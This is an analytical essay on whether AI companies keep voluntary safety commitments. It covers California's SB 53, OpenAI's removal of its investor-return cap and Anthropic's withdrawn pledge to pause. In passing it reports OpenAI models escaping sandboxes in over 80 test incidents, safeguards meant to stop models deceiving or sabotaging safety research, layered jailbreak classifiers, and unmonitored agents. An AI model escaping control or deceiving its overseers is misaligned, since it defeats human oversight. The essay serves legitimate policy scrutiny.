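An early version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. In the last row of the table, that would have equalled about nine hours of delay. A court could also find several violations and fine the company for each.

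The EU fine could plausibly change a company's decision about a short delay, but probably not about a delay lasting years. The Commission's power to order a recall may matter more, because a company can't pay to keep selling a recalled model.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines under SB 53. The law also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

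Companies can support stronger laws too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering its competitors.

### An alleged breach of SB 53

The first public test of whether the law could hold a company to its framework came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the safety documentation that it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

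The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

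OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

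The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the text was ambiguous.

OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Even if that interpretation was correct, outsiders learned of it too late to object. A company that discovers an ambiguity in its framework could instead follow the stricter reading until it has published a clarification.

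The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling or fine has followed, so it remains unsettled whether the framework required the safeguards. The Midas Project can't itself take the question to court.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, but under older laws. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The case still partly concerns promises, because the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies.

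OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The older laws allow a wider range of remedies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 escapes by OpenAI's models, the penalty would be

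80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If it instead counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion. A company can't easily predict such a sum, so these laws may deter it more than SB 53's small, known maximum.

### Who would notice a breach

Nobody can enforce a promise without knowing that the company has broken it. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

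SB 53's reporting rules did not close this gap. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report critical incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the public. Companies also send that office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but outsiders couldn't check whether anyone acted on the warning.

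Employees are often the first to know about a serious danger or a breach of the law. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report either one to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the reporter monthly updates and normally inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

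These protections don't cover telling a journalist or the public. Breaking a purely voluntary promise may not be illegal, so an employee who reports it may be protected only if they also have reason to believe there is a specific and substantial danger.

Anthropic's internal rules partly fill the second gap, because staff can report possible breaches of the voluntary policy itself, anonymously if they wish. At least one recipient must be an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member must receive any report about that officer. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

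Independent evaluators now work inside both companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope matters as much as the right to publish, because an assessor studying how a model reasons may never see the meeting where executives decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

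A delay could also defeat the purpose of a report. If a company releases a model in March and the assessor's warning appears in May, the public learns about the breach too late for the promise to do any good. Unlike bank examiners, these assessors have no legal authority, so they can embarrass a company but can't fine it or make it stop.

### Voluntary promises and federal power

Several AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, and Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal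 controls are due a month later. The deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord itself gives nobody the power to punish one that hasn't.

The government had used a much stronger power in June. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. It had not promised to withdraw them, and no threshold in its policy required it to. It complied because the order was legally binding, and a wilful violation of US export controls can lead to prison.

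Such an order could also stop a careless US rival, which no company can do by pausing alone. But officials don't have to act when a company crosses one of its own thresholds, and they could order a careful company to withdraw its models while leaving a careless one alone. An evaluator should therefore not count the June order as enforcement of any company's promise. Enforcement would require a rule that makes officials act when a company crosses its threshold and breaks its promise.

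## OpenAI's cap on investor returns, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI's cap on investor returns is the closest real counterpart to a windfall clause. If OpenAI had made enormous profits, the cap would have sent most of them to a nonprofit instead of to investors. OpenAI introduced the cap in March 2019 and removed it in October 2025, before any investor is known to have reached a limit.

### How the cap worked

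OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars, largely for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could offer stakes to investors and employees. The nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times the money they put in. Once everyone with a stake had reached their limit, any further returns would belong to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the limit only after the investment had returned $1 billion.

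OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed to investors and staff, so nearly all of that value would go to the nonprofit. But if it had only ordinary success, the nonprofit might get almost nothing. OpenAI said it was legally committed to its mission but might "update our implementation as the world changes", and the cap was part of that implementation.

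The well-known 100-fold limit applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later limits with each investor and expected them to be lower. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". Microsoft's terms were in that range. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft aimed to get back $92 billion on about $13 billion, roughly seven times its money. Limits this low could restrict investors' returns even if OpenAI never came to dominate the world economy.

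### A limit that grew by 20% a year

The cap also loosened over time. In 2023, news outlets reported that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge this. Details emerged in May 2026, when OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial. According to a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, described in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Microsoft's $92 billion limit would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025, until Microsoft had received the full amount.

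The increase worked like interest on an unpaid debt. After four years, even without inflation, Microsoft could claim

$92 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $191 billion.

A 100-fold cap that rose by 20% a year would pass 600-fold after ten years. If OpenAI's value grew more slowly than that and it paid investors nothing in the meantime, they would eventually be entitled to the company's entire value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the terms by pointing out that the investment could have returned nothing.

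David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay everyone up to their limits under the 2023 terms. The nonprofit's fixed claim was $6.08 billion of that, about 2%. Its main asset was its right to whatever remained after those payments, which the 20% increases reduced. Outsiders who knew only the 2019 announcement would have greatly overestimated how firmly the cap limited investors.

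### How OpenAI removed it

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Altman wrote that the cap had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. He added that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to meet demand and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reports that he also expected the new structure to be easier to understand and to make acquisitions easier.

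Competition is a weak reason to remove a limit on extreme profits. If many companies share the market, OpenAI is less likely to make such profits, so investors lose little by keeping the limit. Investors who want it removed presumably think OpenAI might still exceed it. Altman's argument about competition is stronger for the single-digit caps, which could put off new investors when a rival such as Anthropic offered shares with no limit.

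By then OpenAI had also accepted money on terms that made the cap hard to keep. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reports that tens of billions of dollars in recent funding depended on a restructuring. The investment firm SoftBank, for example, could reduce its $30 billion contribution to $20 billion if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company. But Altman said SoftBank was willing to pay in full even with the nonprofit in charge, according to a Parmy Olson column republished by Advisor Perspectives.

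Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the limits that earlier investors had already accepted. He also doubts that people who invested when the company was worth less than $200 billion would have demanded refunds once it was worth $500 billion. Altman's appeal to simplicity doesn't answer this objection, because a simpler structure is a small benefit compared with the sums involved.

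The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence over who would control the company than over the cap. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and OpenAI changed the plan after discussions with her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. She hired an independent financial adviser, and one of her aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit.

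Both officials allowed the deal in October 2025, after securing conditions that mostly concern control and safety. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors, who must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its control rights, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

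Neither Jennings' announcement nor Bonta's agreement includes an estimate of what the nonprofit would have received under the cap. Bonta's agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Other investors and current and former employees hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. Microsoft's stake was therefore worth about $135 billion, already more than its original $92 billion cap on returns.

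### What the nonprofit gave up

A simple calculation shows when the nonprofit is better off with shares. Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for its owners, and C the total that investors and employees could claim under their limits. The nonprofit would have received V − C under the cap, or nothing if V was below C. As a shareholder it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, which gives V = C ÷ 0.74.

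If C is $1 trillion, the cap pays more than the shares only when OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. The $1 trillion figure is only illustrative, but it is about what Schizer's $275 billion would become after seven annual increases of 20%, if every claim grew at that rate and OpenAI paid nobody in the meantime.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Value of 26% of the shares |
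|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Shares are therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI has ordinary success, and the cap is far better if OpenAI becomes the most valuable company in history. If the only possible outcomes were $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion, the cap would be worth more on average if the larger one had more than a 2% chance. A charity could still reasonably prefer the shares, because at a 2% chance the cap would have a 98% chance of paying nothing, and because the first $100 billion might do more good than the last.

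The cap looks better for the nonprofit with the lower figure for C. If C is $275 billion, the cap and the shares would give the nonprofit the same amount at a valuation of $372 billion, and OpenAI was already worth more than that when the deal closed. At $500 billion, the cap would have given the nonprofit $225 billion, compared with $130 billion in shares. At the $852 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, the figures are $577 billion and $222 billion. Mowshowitz, using an earlier estimate of $272 billion for C, thought the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion and plausibly more than $500 billion. But a fixed C of about $275 billion overstates the loss, because it leaves out the 20% increases and the claims of people who invested after 2023.

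The calculation treats V as a single payment and ignores taxes. It also assumes that the Foundation keeps its full 26%, although selling new shares to other investors would reduce that percentage. This may have already happened. OpenAI representatives testified in 2026 that the stake was worth nearly $200 billion, somewhat less than 26% of $852 billion, which is about $222 billion.

The most debatable assumption is that OpenAI would be worth the same with or without the cap. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, testified that the new structure can attract a broader range of investment. If so, the Foundation may own a smaller share of a larger company. With C at $275 billion, a company worth $500 billion under the cap would need to be worth $865 billion without it for the Foundation's stake to be worth as much. OpenAI almost reached that value within a year, though nobody can tell how much of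 the growth came from removing the cap. In the extreme case, with C at $1 trillion, a company worth $10 trillion under the cap would need to be worth about $35 trillion without it, and easier fundraising is unlikely to make that much difference.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, the company's value would have to exceed $5 trillion, so the warrant would affect only the last row of the table. PitchBook (2026) notes that the number of shares it covers is undisclosed.

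Even so, it is possible to work out the most the warrant could add, if the set price is ten times the 2025 share price. The Foundation would then profit only from growth beyond $5 trillion. The other shareholders would keep at least 74% of the first $5 trillion, or $3.7 trillion, however many shares the warrant covered. If OpenAI was worth $10 trillion, the Foundation could therefore have at most

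$10 trillion − $3.7 trillion = $6.3 trillion,

compared with $9 trillion under the cap. If the warrant covered a tenth as many shares as already exist, the Foundation would have about $2.9 trillion.

The date also matters because the warrant pays in 2040. If OpenAI had paid investors nothing by then, 15 years of 20% annual increases would have raised their claims from $275 billion to about $4.2 trillion. The cap would then leave the nonprofit about $5.8 trillion of a $10 trillion company, which a very generous warrant could match. By agreeing to those increases in 2023, two years before it removed the cap, OpenAI gave away part of what the nonprofit would receive in the extreme case.

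### Breach, renegotiation or improvement

The exchange was arguably an improvement because the nonprofit now has assets it can spend. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said at a company event that "great things can start happening much sooner". In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. The Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By the end of the year it had $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion.

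Most of this wealth is still on paper, and the Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that the organization is not legally a foundation, so it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

The new control rights might be worth more than the lost money. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that these rights come from a special class of share, so the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still control the company's board. Even Mowshowitz thought the terms were about as good as anyone could have hoped for. However, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no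 evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit also controlled OpenAI before the deal, so it did not gain this control in exchange for giving up the cap.

It is hard to call the removal a legal breach. OpenAI had reserved the right to update the structure, the nonprofit's board approved the deal unanimously, and both attorneys general let it proceed. Musk's lawyers argued that the move to a for-profit business had violated a charitable trust created by his donations (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that he lost. But his loss doesn't show that 26% was a fair price for the nonprofit's rights.

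No one negotiating the removal of the cap had a strong reason to insist on better terms for the public. Investors gained uncapped returns, and the company found it easier to raise money. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission, but most were also going to run the new company. OpenAI's 2019 rules barred directors with financial stakes from voting on conflicts between investors and the mission. But a director without a stake can still want the company to grow, so this rule was not enough to make the board an independent negotiator for the nonprofit.

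An evaluator could have spotted this weakness in 2019, since the public was supposed to receive the benefits but had no say in changing the terms. Six years without a breach were weak evidence that the cap would hold, and OpenAI's growth was a more useful warning. By 2025 its valuation had passed the $275 billion needed to pay everyone up to their 2023 limits, so keeping the cap was about to become expensive for investors. OpenAI could have made the cap more credible by requiring that any change be preceded by a published estimate of what the nonprofit would lose and approved by trustees with no role in the company.

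## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

The history of Anthropic's pledge to pause is more informative than that of OpenAI's cap, because one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy took effect. In May 2025, the company applied stricter safeguards to a new model, as its policy required, although it had just narrowed one of the requirements. Nine months later, it withdrew the pledge to pause.

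### What the company promised

The first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Existing models were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was for more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill them in as it learned more.

The pledge was a single sentence, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding level. The company had to have the right safeguards ready, but it did not have to prove that a model was safe. Some outsiders took the pledge to be stricter. Semafor reported that Anthropic would have had to stop training at a threshold unless it could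 be certain the AI would be safe.

Anthropic's staff encouraged people to take the pledge seriously. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the security requirements could trigger a pause on their own. He thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on whether they would, and by April 2026 the market's probability had fallen to about 0%.

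Habryka also says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. These were private conversations, and Habryka is a critic of the company. But Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, has conceded that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault.

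Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal when he worked with METR on the idea in 2023, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it was bound.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The ASL-3 safeguards against misuse were mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could not prove that Claude Opus 4 posed this danger, but it could not rule it out either, a situation Karnofsky calls the grey zone. It activated the safeguards anyway when it released the model on 22 May 2025.

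Anthropic thus accepted the burden of proof, which a company looking for a way out would have refused. Later evidence suggests that this caution was sensible. Anthropic reported that more powerful models kept appearing before laboratory studies could finish. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Amodei, by October 2026, described concerning trial results and possible attempts at bioweapons misuse that the company had blocked.

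The company had been preparing for months. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for four layers of protection against misuse. The first layer controls who has what kind of access, so only vetted partners, such as safety testers, can use the model with adjusted safeguards. In the second, classifiers check both the user's question, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, and the model's answer. They check the answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut it off partway through.

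The third layer examines conversations without making the user wait. A small model might scan them and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. The fourth layer deals with jailbreaks that get through. Once Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it retrains the classifiers to recognise it and can adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

ASL-3 also required better protection against theft of the model's weights. Much of this work went into limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's network. To see why that helps, suppose that the weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy them in 100 seconds. At 10 megabytes a second, it would take

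1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 100,000 seconds,

or nearly 28 hours, which gives the company much more time to notice.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something much like the policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them running cheaply, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. They also had to decide who deserved an exemption and make sure partners selling access to the models ran the same checks. Many of the people involved had other priorities and different bosses, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate.

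Publishing the reasoning helped as well. In May 2025, Anthropic released a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Karnofsky helped invent these policies, so he has some interest in showing that they worked. But he is frank about their failures, and he is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received. His description of how the policy changed people's priorities is the best available evidence that the commitment was more than symbolic.

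The cost of the safeguards is harder to establish. In February 2026, Anthropic described the costs as reasonable, without giving figures. In October, Amodei listed the biological safeguards among measures that had been very costly to the company commercially. Both descriptions could be true, since a large company can reasonably bear a large cost. But the size of the cost matters, because keeping a promise is stronger evidence of a company's intentions when the promise is expensive. To judge how expensive this one was, outsiders would need to know how much computing power the classifiers use, how many harmless requests they block, and how much staff time they take.

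*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safeguard classifiers. The company therefore retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had sincerely tried to keep its promise, but outsiders could not have learned from the 2025 announcement that the protection was incomplete.

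### Narrowing the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats its ASL-3 security standard covered. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer required protection against an employee with the skill to steal a model for personal gain.

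Anthropic called this a minor revision in its public log and referred readers to the policy's changelog for details. Karnofsky's later account suggests a reason. Some people at the company believed ASL-3 security meant stopping even technically sophisticated employees who were authorised to use the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably meets even without the limits on outgoing data.

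If the stricter interpretation was correct, the amendment let Anthropic avoid delaying the model or admitting that it was not meeting its own standard. Mowshowitz complains more generally that the company changed requirements when they became inconvenient, and says openly abandoning a commitment is better than quietly rewriting it just before a release.

The change weakened the requirement just before Anthropic had to meet it, so it deserves little benefit of the doubt, although it could be defended as clarifying a standard that people inside the company had interpreted differently. Anthropic did publish the change before the release, and it still went ahead with the safeguards against outside thieves. It could also have explained which insiders it couldn't stop and why it thought releasing the model was acceptable anyway.

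In May 2025, Anthropic kept the parts of its promise that it could meet without a delay and rewrote a part that might have required one.

### Pressure over the next thresholds

The next thresholds would have required much more of Anthropic. One, added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another covered a dramatic acceleration of AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood that crossing either would require the company to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers.

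According to Karnofsky, the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. The new goals were so daunting that staff saw two basic options. They could gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable, and compared this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal best than when trying to break the world record.

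Karnofsky says the same thresholds created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough, because a pause would have badly damaged the company with little apparent benefit to the public. He felt this pressure himself, but he does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

His testimony about the pressure is strong evidence because it reflects badly on his employer. His view that the judgments were reasonable is weaker evidence, since he took part in the work and people under pressure to reach a conclusion usually find their reasons for it convincing. METR agreed that models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, which gives his view some outside support, but only for one of the thresholds.

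Karnofsky thought the required security was out of reach without a long pause. Anthropic supported this view by citing a report from the research organisation RAND, which describes five levels of security for model weights. RAND considered the highest level, SL5, "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

However, Anthropic had set itself a lower standard than SL5. GovAI equates the old policy's ASL-4 security standard with RAND's fourth level, SL4, which also protects against state-level thieves. The impossibility of SL5 doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't have met its own standard. The case for abandoning that standard rests mainly on Karnofsky's judgement about timing and his view that extreme security is incompatible with developing AI quickly. Losing speed would be a serious drawback, but the pledge was supposed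 to make the company choose between speed and adequate protection.

Anthropic could have avoided the choice more quietly by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. It says it considered this but decided it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Dropping the requirements openly was more honest than making them easy to meet, and more honest than the footnote of May 2025.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

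Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main changes, apart from the new automated-research threshold, were these:

| Part of the policy | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards fall behind | Promised, subject to an escape clause | No general promise |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
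| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | Added |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reporting on risk | Mainly documents about individual models | An overall report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

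GovAI points out that Anthropic weakened only its promises about future protections and lowered none of its existing ones. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy without explanation. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as something to assess but not as a formal category.

Anthropic intends the roadmap to put pressure on staff without threatening a pause. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people who report them for rewards through its bug bounty programme. Another is to use AI to search the company's development records for signs of misbehaviour by people or models.

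On 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals. It had launched a set of "moonshot" security research projects and had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than making a model secure, so these early successes are weak evidence of how the company will handle the harder goals. Anthropic did replace the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out.

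In version 3.1, published the same day, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. The company said that this had also been true under version 3.0. The statement adds no commitment, because a company can stop work whether or not its policy says so, but it does correct anyone who thought that Anthropic had promised never to pause. GovAI also found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep even the unconditional promises in version 3.0.

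In November 2026, Anthropic began a training delay of at least six weeks. The delay shows that the company will sometimes slow down without a binding rule, but Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long.

Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Thomas says staff had wide access to early discussion of something similar that January. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the changes very shortly before publication. For about a year, outsiders were relying on a pledge that people inside the company were working to replace. An earlier warning that the pledge was under review would have helped anyone deciding whether to work for Anthropic or to trust voluntary commitments, although companies often debate policies in private and this debate might have ended differently.

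### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Few critics argue that Anthropic should have kept the pledge whatever the consequences, and Mowshowitz says essentially nobody does. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of the policy. In his view, a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had accidentally committed itself to leaving the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back. He called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it but should never have published it. He still wants the company held accountable for breaking its word.

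Critics complain that people relied on the pledge. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He also said they had used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation.

Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but he thought the earlier impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. That impression also proved wrong. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls employees citing it in 2022 as a reason to worry less, then citing the scaling policy instead once the impression no longer held.

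Thomas disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh about regulation. He said that trying out if-then commitments voluntarily was meant to make governments more likely to adopt them, and that if the commitments worked badly, at least they would not have been written into law. This is a good argument for testing a rule before legislating, but it also meant that the company running the test could end it whenever it liked, and the public had no legal protection when it did.

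Karnofsky argues that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that people should judge a revision on its merits. He thinks rigid promises can commit a company to the wrong work. For example, he now worries that ASL-3's emphasis on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would have made it more secure in general. He also rejected waiting until the company had to invoke its escape clause. He thought other developers would by then have taken the change as a sign that they could drop such commitments as soon as it was inconvenient to keep them.

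He is right that the text allowed revisions, and the security example shows why a company might need them. But readers could not tell from a right to revise that Anthropic would drop its central promise when keeping it became difficult. Thomas says that no version of the policy was clear about what a "commitment" meant, but that the first version made it sound firm. Readers therefore had good reason to think that Anthropic had promised to pause. It broke that promise in the ordinary sense of the word, even though it followed its own rules for amending the policy.

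GovAI's researchers took a more favourable view of the new version. They thought the roadmap and risk reports partly made up for the lost pledge, and noted that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they had reservations, because Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

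Chris Painter of METR had similarly mixed views. He liked the public reporting but worried about losing thresholds that could work as a tripwire. Without them, danger might rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

The argument continued into the autumn, when Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic's recent failings. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and he cited sacrifices Anthropic had already made, such as supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz had suggested in April that such actions are a better guide than promises, because he has more hope that a lab will take a stand now than later. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost, though it is debatable whether a six-week delay is long enough to count.

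### What METR's review found

GovAI's researchers thought the value of version 3.0 would depend on how Anthropic carried it out. The August 2026 risk report was an early test. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest once bad news could no longer force a pause, and the report did contain bad news. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the gap in its classifiers. Mowshowitz lists other problems from the report, including a case in which unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources with nobody monitoring them, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

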